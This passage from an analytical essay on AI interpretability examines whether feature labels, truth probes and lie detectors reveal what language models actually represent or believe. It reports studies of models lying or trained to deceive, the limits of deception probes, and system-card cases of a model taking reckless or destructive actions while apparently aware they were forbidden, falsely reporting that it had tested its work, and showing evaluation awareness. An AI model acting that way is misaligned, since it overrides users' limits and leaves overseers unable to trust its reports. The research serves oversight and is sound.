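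The researchers used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and reported cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". In causal terms, the first copy turned certain activations into descriptions that mention an evaluation, while the model's own output did not mention one. This causal version of the finding is still useful, because auditors can use the descriptions to decide what to investigate. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors did better with the tool than without it.

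The causal version leaves out whether the model was right. A model's belief that it is being evaluated is true during an audit. If the same activations occurred while the model was helping a customer, the belief would be false, and someone might explain the model's odd behaviour by that mistake. In the causal version, one can say only that the same pattern occurred in both settings.

The training also doesn't ensure that the descriptions are good translations. It rewards any text from which the second copy can rebuild the vector, so a private code would be rewarded as much as plain English. Both copies start with the original model's command of English, which makes ordinary descriptions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. They found that the descriptions nevertheless became more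 informative during training in three models, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. These checks give a deflationist good reason to rely on the descriptions, but a robust realist will want to know whether passing them makes a translation correct or only useful.

Another line of work at Anthropic raises this question in a small way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an activation by the words it makes more likely. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that such a pattern means the model has a word "on its mind". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined the method, partly by filtering out "spurious" words. A word might count as spurious because it names a concept that the model was not representing, or just because it doesn't help anyone identify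 the steps by which the model reached its answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's evaluations test for such intermediate steps, so the second, deflationary standard is enough for their purposes.

### How well the labels hold up

Ronge and colleagues used openly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce Anthropic's published results on features. They extracted features that people could label and steered the model with some of them. But the steering was fragile, and whether it worked depended on the layer, the steering strength, and the context. Features on similar themes were difficult to tell apart, and some activated in unexpected ways. Because the study used a different model from Anthropic's, it counts against the original claims only if similar features arise in different models, an assumption Ronge and colleagues make explicit.

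A more basic check is to label the features of an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes one by Heap and colleagues that compared trained language models with models whose weights were random. In several settings, the features of both kinds of model received similar average interpretability scores. This can happen because a random network still turns similar inputs into similar vectors, so some of its directions will respond to recognisable kinds of text.

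Theories of content differ on this result. Features of a random network can carry information about the text, so a purely informational theory may give them content. A theory based on function gives them none, because no training selected them for anything. A deflationist can use the label "Texas" to predict when such a feature is active, but the label does little to explain the network's answers, which are noise. A high score for a label therefore cannot show that a feature has content in any sense that involves learning.

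Retraining an autoencoder can also change which features it finds. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only the random initial values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features between runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even recurring features may not mean what their labels suggest.

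Such differences arise partly because several dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. For example, a network might read about the capital, rivers or food of Texas, California or Ohio, and each of its activation vectors might be the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, s for the state and t for the topic. A dictionary with six entries, three for states and three for topics, rebuilds every vector exactly as s + t. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "Texan food", also rebuilds every vector exactly.

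Many autoencoders are trained to keep the sum of the feature strengths low. For the first dictionary this sum is 1 + 1 = 2. In the second, each entry is (s + t)/√2, so the sum is a single strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. For the same network, training therefore favours the dictionary with nine entries over the one with six, although the larger dictionary has no feature for Texas.

This is a difficulty for anyone who infers robust content directly from an autoencoder's dictionary. It does not rule out robust content, because the vector for Texas is still a direction in the network's activation space even if the autoencoder does not list it. Researchers can change a state along that direction and see whether later layers respond in the same way for food, rivers and capitals.

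When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features an autoencoder should find. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test with 128 known features and a type of autoencoder that could use only a fixed number, K, of its entries for each input. It recovered 98.4% of the features when K was 20, but only 23.4% when K was 50. Researchers have no list of the true features for a real language model, so a poor setting may be hard to detect.

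### Predicting, steering and using

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that much disagreement about features comes from failing to distinguish claims that need different tests. For example, one could claim that a feature predicts whether a review is positive, that changing the feature makes the model write more positively, or that the model uses the feature when it judges a review. Evidence for either of the first two claims does not establish the third.

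Prediction is the easiest to show because it needs only a probe. Steering requires intervening on the network, and strong interventions can push it into states it would not reach on its own. In an experiment that Ronge and colleagues describe, Anthropic's researchers forced a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activity. When asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store, the model changed its answer from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

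Steering can also succeed without a sparse autoencoder. One benchmark measured how well researchers could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, and the corresponding method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The methods changed activations at different layers, so the gap may not be due to the features.

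Researchers can even steer a network with a direction that it does not use. Lamsiyah and colleagues take this example from Makelov and colleagues. Suppose a state has two entries, (x, y), where x is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer uses x. The entry y is normally 0, and would change the verdict if it rose to 1. The network reaches its verdicts in some other way.

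Now take the direction (1, 1)/√2. Its strength is 1/√2 in the state (1, 0) for a positive review and −1/√2 in the state (−1, 0) for a negative one, so it predicts which kind of review the network is reading. If a researcher gives the negative state the strength of the positive one, the state becomes

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Since y is now 1, the verdict changes. The direction predicts sentiment and steers the verdict, but the network doesn't use it when it normally judges reviews. A theory of content that requires use, such as Shea's, therefore implies that the direction does not represent sentiment. A deflationist who cares only about predicting and steering might accept the sentiment label, but one who wants to explain the unaltered network should reject it.

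Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network doesn't use a feature. If the network has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature it uses on one route may change nothing. The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence than a single successful intervention, because the researchers took the "California" features from a prompt that activates them naturally and found several of the effects that their graph predicted, but it does not rule out every other pathway.

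A feature's use may also differ from what its label suggests. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a "green" feature changed the probability of the final word, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. In ordinary texts the "green" feature is active on the word "green", even when it is misspelt. At the line break it works more like a plan to end the line with that word. If the line ends with a different word, the plan has failed, but it wasn't false. The researchers found features like these in about half the poems they studied.

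### Causal abstraction and loose mappings

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a precise account of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. They treat both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing some from others. A mapping τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and a second mapping ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

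τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

One of their examples is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs, a₁ and a₂, match, and B₂ is 1 if the last two match. The output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. In a small network that implements this algorithm, two units compute max(0, a₁ − a₂) and max(0, a₂ − a₁). These are equal exactly when a₁ and a₂ match, so the mapping sets B₁ to 1 when the units are equal. One would naturally say that the pair of units represents whether a₁ and a₂ match.

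For the Dallas prompt, a suitable algorithm computes State from City and Capital from State. If the mapping takes the value of State from the "Texas" and "California" groups, changing State to California in the algorithm corresponds to the swap that produced "Sacramento".

But a looser mapping can satisfy the same condition. Suppose the mapping determines State from the network's first-layer vector for the city's name. It translates the vectors for Dallas, Houston and every other Texan city as "Texas", and those for Oakland and Fresno as "California". Changing State to California then means replacing the vector for "Dallas" with the one for "Oakland". Any network that answers such questions correctly will produce "Sacramento", as the algorithm requires. By this standard, the first-layer vector for "Dallas" already represents Texas, even though the mapping supplies all the information about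 which state each city is in.

Mappings that recombine variables cause a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues describe a second device that computes whether the first two inputs match, and separately computes the final output from all four inputs. No single variable in it records whether the last two inputs match, but they match exactly when the device's two computed values are equal. A mapping that can combine these values therefore translates the device into the original algorithm, and so provides a variable for something the device never computed as a separate step. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser limits on mappings may admit "an excess of representational claims".

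They propose to approach the problem through generalisation and prediction, which helps with the list of cities. Someone who has fitted that mapping to Dallas and Oakland cannot extend it to Amarillo without consulting an atlas, whereas a mapping based on the "Texas" group predicts what will happen when the prompt mentions Amarillo. A deflationist can simply prefer the mappings that predict best, but a robust realist needs limits that hold whatever anyone wants to predict, such as Lewis's preference for natural properties, and has to show that a network's states respect them.

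### What researchers commit themselves to

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. It defines an account of a network as faithful if the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations; matching the outputs alone is not enough. This is a robust view about mechanisms, since there is a fact about which intermediate values occur. It doesn't require a robust view about content, because the values can be compared layer by layer whether or not they are about anything.

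Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute content to the mechanisms when they describe them as computations over representations. They adopt Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent, which presupposes a standard of correctness. But they also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever wants it. A deflationist could agree with nearly all of this. Robust content is necessary only for the stronger claim that a network contains knowledge, which may be true or false regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

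The strong feature hypothesis depends much more clearly on robust content. Under this hypothesis, every step of a network's computation consists of operations on directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand in isolation, so a long enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network. A weaker hypothesis is only that networks represent many things as directions. Strong evidence supports it, and a deflationist can accept it as a claim about which directions are worth labelling.

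There are good reasons to doubt the strong version. With enough entries, an autoencoder could have one for every passage in its data, which would catalogue the data without explaining anything. Some directions may serve only the network's internal processing, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times, and have no meaning in terms of the input or output text. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, without any state that represents the reason. Labels can also just postpone the explanation. If a network detects Arabic by means of an "Arabic" feature, we still need to explain how that feature detects Arabic, and whether it responds to the alphabet or to the grammar. These doubts suggest that a feature's content, if it has any, depends on what the rest of the network does with it, but they do not show that features lack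 robust content.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers a more thorough dependence of this kind. According to holism, a word means what it does partly because of its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, because they place words with similar meanings close together in a vector space. A word can have the same meaning in two models with quite different spaces if its nearest neighbours are the same in both. Features seem to conflict with holism, since they suggest that a word's meaning is built from parts, with "king" composed of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod argues that holism is compatible with features, provided that they are countable.

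Holism would make the instability of features less worrying, because the relations among words in a space stay the same even if two autoencoders divide up that space differently. These relations are facts about the model whether or not anyone describes them, so in this respect a holist can be a realist. But Grindrod offers holism as the picture of meaning that language models suggest, without claiming that it is true of language. Similarity among words, like any other structure, also does not fix truth conditions by itself, so someone who wants robust truth conditions has to add something to the relations.

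Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete catalogues. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team's main aim had been to decompose models fully into interpretable components.

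Much of this work needs only a deflationary reading. A monitor that raises an alarm before a model does something harmful is useful whatever its signals are about. But Lindsey also describes investigations into models that exploited real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. To conclude that a model misunderstood its instructions rather than disregarded them, investigators have to say that one of its internal states misrepresented the instructions.

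## Truth, belief and deception read from activations

Someone who says something false may be lying or mistaken, depending on what they believe. Researchers try to draw the same distinction for language models, mainly with truth probes, which estimate from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If a probe classifies a statement as true but the model labels it false, researchers may say that the model's answer contradicts its belief.

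### Training a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical procedure. They collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", label each one true or false, and run it through a model. They record the activation vector h at the last token, where the model can draw on the whole sentence, and subtract the average vector μ. Training then looks for a direction w that makes

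p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for statements labelled false. For example, if w is (2, −1) and h − μ is (1, 0.5), then w·(h − μ) is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Researchers call w a truth direction.

The labels come from the researchers' judgements about geography or arithmetic. Training fits the probe to those judgements without measuring what the model believes. By the truth schema, a researcher who labels "Paris is in France" true is only asserting that Paris is in France. The probe is therefore trained to separate activations on sentences she would assert from activations on sentences she would deny, which requires no robust notion of truth. If the model had learned a false belief, a probe that detected this belief would be marked wrong.

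Researchers also have to choose statements that hardly anyone disputes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein point out that for these statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe with a perfect score might be detecting one of these properties instead of truth.

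### Early probes and negation

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without labels, by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The next year, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained accurate classifiers on labelled statements, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a simple direction separates true statements from false ones.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method also failed on negated sentences.

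Poulis and colleagues examined this failure across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They used AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would do this, because "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

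### How far truth directions generalise

Some truth directions now pass the negation test on subjects far from their training data. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction to Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations together with their negations. Applied unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models, the direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on other statements. Fine-tuning had taught the models to accept different sets of claims, or "worlds". If a model accepts the claims of its own world, negating one of them should lower the reading along the direction, while negating a rival world's claim should raise it. This happened in all 12 cases that could be tested.

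This is better evidence about belief than a high score on city facts, because the readings followed what each model had learned to accept. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A model trained on texts about one world will also assign that world's claims a higher probability as text, and probably their negations a lower one, so the negation test does not rule out that the probes track likelihood.

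*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the others, but they did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defies the user's expectations and counts as the lie. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a general direction exists, although training on one type of statement does not find it.

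The researchers also tested whether such directions affect a smaller Llama model's answers to factual questions. Adding a direction specific to one type of statement raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions did not test. Still, Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may be able to read a general direction that plays no part in producing the model's answers.

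Truth is also harder to read from activations when a statement takes several steps to evaluate. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the longer lists. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. The largest model in these experiments had about nine billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

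### When the researcher changes the labels

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how a probe changes when researchers change which statements they label as true. They ran 16 models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some statements were true and some false. Others were fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", or contained invented words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

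The first probe separated true statements from all the rest. Retraining it with the invented statements counted as true flipped its judgements on about 4.8% of the genuinely true statements about cities, 12.2% of those about medicine and 40.6% of those about word definitions. Counting fictional statements as true flipped at most 8.2%.

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements expose weaknesses in how models encode truth. The activations partly support this. In the word definitions, the activations for invented statements were much closer to those for true statements than the activations for fictional statements were, so a straight boundary had to turn a long way to put invented and true statements on the same side. But the models did not change during the experiment. The paper's "belief set" for a model is the set of true statements that a probe classifies as true, and by that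 standard a model's beliefs would change whenever someone retrained a classifier on new labels. The flips therefore show that a probe's output can't simply be what the model believes. A robust realist has to explain which of the two boundaries, if either, belongs to the model, while a deflationist can choose the one that suits the purpose but should report the choice.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

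Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Can a deflationist accept it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on settled questions that the model should have learned about | Yes, because the truth schema for English sentences is enough to define "right" |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite readings, rewordings get the same one, and readings for "p and q" fit those for p and for q | Yes, as a pattern in the readings |
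| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | Yes, because its main purpose is to be useful to researchers |
| Use | The state affects the output in a role appropriate for belief | Only after explaining "appropriate for belief" in terms of causes and effects |

Uniformity is harder to justify on a robust reading, because a model might represent truths about cities in one way and truths about medicine in another, and both representations could be real. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would in some sense have beliefs, but think researchers could do little with them. Their criteria all have a practical purpose, which is to show when it is helpful to treat a state as a belief.

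They illustrate use with a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Suppose researchers find the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and shift it towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. A deflationist can describe the result without ascribing content to the state by saying the new advice would be good if umbrellas did not keep people dry.

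This description assumes that the model is trying to help. If it were trying to get people wet, believing that umbrellas keep people dry would give it a reason to recommend something else. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs are useful to deceivers as well as to honest speakers, so researchers cannot check for use without some idea of the model's goal. Another difficulty is that in the steering results of Ying and colleagues, the direction that did best on uniformity seemed to do worse on use than the narrower ones.

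### A probe and a model disagree about 100 statements

Suppose that researchers tell a model to play a dishonest quiz contestant and ask it to call each of 100 statements true or false. Half of the statements are true. A probe reads the activations at the end of each statement, before the model answers, with these invented results:

| | Model answers "true" | Model answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
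| Probe reads "true" | 44 (42 of them true) | 12 (8 of them true) | 56 |
| Probe reads "false" | 4 (none true) | 40 (none true) | 44 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The probe is right about 94 statements and the model about 86, and they disagree about 16. For the 12 statements in the top right cell, the table records only that the probe and the model gave different verdicts, which is not enough to conclude that the model believes the statements but says they are false.

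On a deflationary reading, "the model believes p but says not-p" adds predictions about the model's behaviour outside the table. Without the role, the model should call p true. It should also answer related questions as if p were true, and shifting the state towards falsity should change those answers.

Suppose the researchers ask about the 12 statements again without the role, and the model now calls the 8 true ones true but still calls the other 4 false. A deflationist can keep the description for the first 8 if the other predictions also hold. For the remaining 4, it is simpler to say that the probe was wrong and the model answered honestly. If the model also correctly rejects the 4 statements in the bottom left cell when asked without the role, the number of apparent lies falls from 16 to 12.

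On a robust reading, the same sentence also states a fact about each state at the time of the first answer, whatever the model says later. Perhaps the model believed those 4 false statements while it was playing the contestant, and dropping the role changed its beliefs. It would then have told the truth by accident when it contradicted them. A deflationist could also accept this description if it predicted further results better than "the probe made a mistake" does. If no result favoured either description, she would say there was nothing left to find out, while a realist could say one of them was still correct.

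### Does lying require robust content?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so those 4 correct answers could not be lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the speaker believes the statement to be false, so a true statement can be a lie. It defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. A deflationist can accept that account of belief as it stands, since it mentions only behaviour.

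A lie requires more than a stable difference between internal states that affects what the model does. A faulty smoke alarm can have such a difference without lying. Suppose its sensor detects smoke and starts a fan, but a broken wire keeps its light green. Many theories would say that the sensor state robustly represents smoke, so lying must require something besides robust content.

One thing the light lacks is the right connection between the state and the false signal. It would stay green whatever the sensor detected, whereas a liar says that p is false because she takes it to be true. Researchers can test for this connection in the quiz contestant by shifting the state for a true statement towards falsity. If the model is systematically giving the opposite of what it believes, its answer should change from "false" to "true". A deflationist can use this causal test.

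The belief must also exist before the statement. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) criticises a study of guessing games in which a model is supposed to keep a secret concept in mind while answering questions about it. The study treated a later readout of the concept as a belief the model already held. But the model may not have settled on any concept until the readout, in which case its earlier answers did not contradict a belief it held.

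Even a state with the right timing and effects may concern something other than truth. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on statements that defy expectations had an AUROC of only 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it tended to get them backwards. It may have been tracking what the user expected. A deflationist can look for the description that covers the widest range of effects. Cooney and colleagues trained models to treat every user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. One of these models translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The description "the user is female" explains both the translation and the model's written reasoning, in which the model stated that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing it. A deflationist can therefore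 justify calling the denial a lie without appealing to a special relation between the state and the user's gender.

Robust content matters when two descriptions of a state fit all of its effects, but only one would make the model's statement a lie. For example, a model might assert something while in a state that could mean either "this is false" or "the people rating my answers would mark this wrong". If the state means the first, the model is lying, but if it means the second, the model may just be ignoring its raters. If no test separates the two, a deflationist has to say there is no fact about whether the model lied. That would matter to someone who wants to blame the model, but rarely to someone who wants to stop it from misleading people.

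Content alone does not separate lying from acting, either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a common type of deception probe often flags fiction and role-play, though a novelist who writes a false sentence does not assert it. Cooney and colleagues point out that some role-playing prompts might make a model sincerely adopt the false belief, so even the quiz contestant may not be lying.

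### The same words, honest and dishonest

A lie and an honest answer can be worded identically. Al Zami and colleagues studied models' replies of "I do not know the answer." to questions about hazardous subjects. Of Llama 3.3 70B's replies, 78 were lies, because the model had shown that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest.

To separate them, the researchers took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They added the same denial after every question and subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This "knowledge direction" separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth. Directions based on honest and dishonest characters mostly followed the wording of a reply, so they didn't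 help when the wording was the same.

The knowledge direction is a promising candidate for the difference that matters, but the two sets of questions also differed in topic and form. A classifier that saw only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on a second set of questions that the researchers matched more closely. The direction may therefore partly reflect the kind of question the model is reading, not only whether the model has an answer.

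### Models trained to lie

Testing a lie detector requires examples where someone already knows what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because establishing a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. They reviewed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the sentence automatically.

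They trained 13 models of their own and kept only the answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, one pair of models acted on their hidden belief about the user's gender in 78% of new situations where it was relevant.

Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models told because of a prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief.

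Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many from a "strong hope" that they will support highly confident claims about what a model believes. A detector can fulfil the weak hope by picking up general misbehaviour, without identifying beliefs in any sense. The strong hope requires detectors that remain reliable in untested situations, and Cooney and colleagues consider this well beyond current methods. Deflationists and realists have equal reason to want such reliability.

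A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught just 18.9% of cases when its threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns.

### "Aware that these actions are transgressive"

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to the card's summary, interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries them out.

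Anthropic trained probes for concerns such as dishonesty and ran them on every transcript during most of the later training. Claude-based software filtered the transcripts with the highest readings, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. An automated investigator then examined concerning transcripts for signs that the model's internal representations were inconsistent with its stated reasoning. It mainly used the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turns activations into written descriptions. Anthropic says it does not treat these descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts.

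In causal terms, a finding of this kind is that the activations during a harmful action produce descriptions of wrongdoing, although the model's own reasoning doesn't mention any. Calling the model "aware" adds that it believes, correctly, that its action breaks a rule. A simpler explanation is that the activations reflect the topic of a restriction mentioned in the prompt. Researchers could test this by comparing cases in which the model breaks the restriction with cases in which it reads the same restriction and obeys it. If the descriptions mention wrongdoing in both, they are poor evidence that the model recognises its action as wrong.

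Interventions could show whether the recognition affects what the model does. Anthropic intervened on a related state, the model's awareness that something may be grading its work, and found that steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. This is evidence that the model uses the state, but it does not show whether the state's content is "a grader will see this" or something broader, such as "this should look good".

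For training purposes, a deflationary reading of "aware" is enough. Stating a rule more clearly may help if a model breaks it because nothing inside the model registers it, but probably won't help if something does register the rule and the model breaks it anyway. Developers can act on this difference without deciding whether the internal state is robustly about the rule.

The card also describes a case in which the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. The false report alone doesn't show that the model lied, because it could have lost track of what it had done. Calling the report a lie requires evidence that an internal state represented that the test had not been run as the model wrote the report, and that changing this state would have changed what the model wrote or why it wrote it.

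Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". This claim can be true if activations differ between tests and ordinary use, even if the model does not believe it is being tested.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how the company scored this more demanding claim for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. A judge model rates each transcript from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does, and scores of 6 or more mean that the readouts connect it to a concrete choice. The scale thus includes something like Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, and 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more. But a judge that finds a connection by reading descriptions has not shown that the model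 would have chosen differently without the awareness. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.
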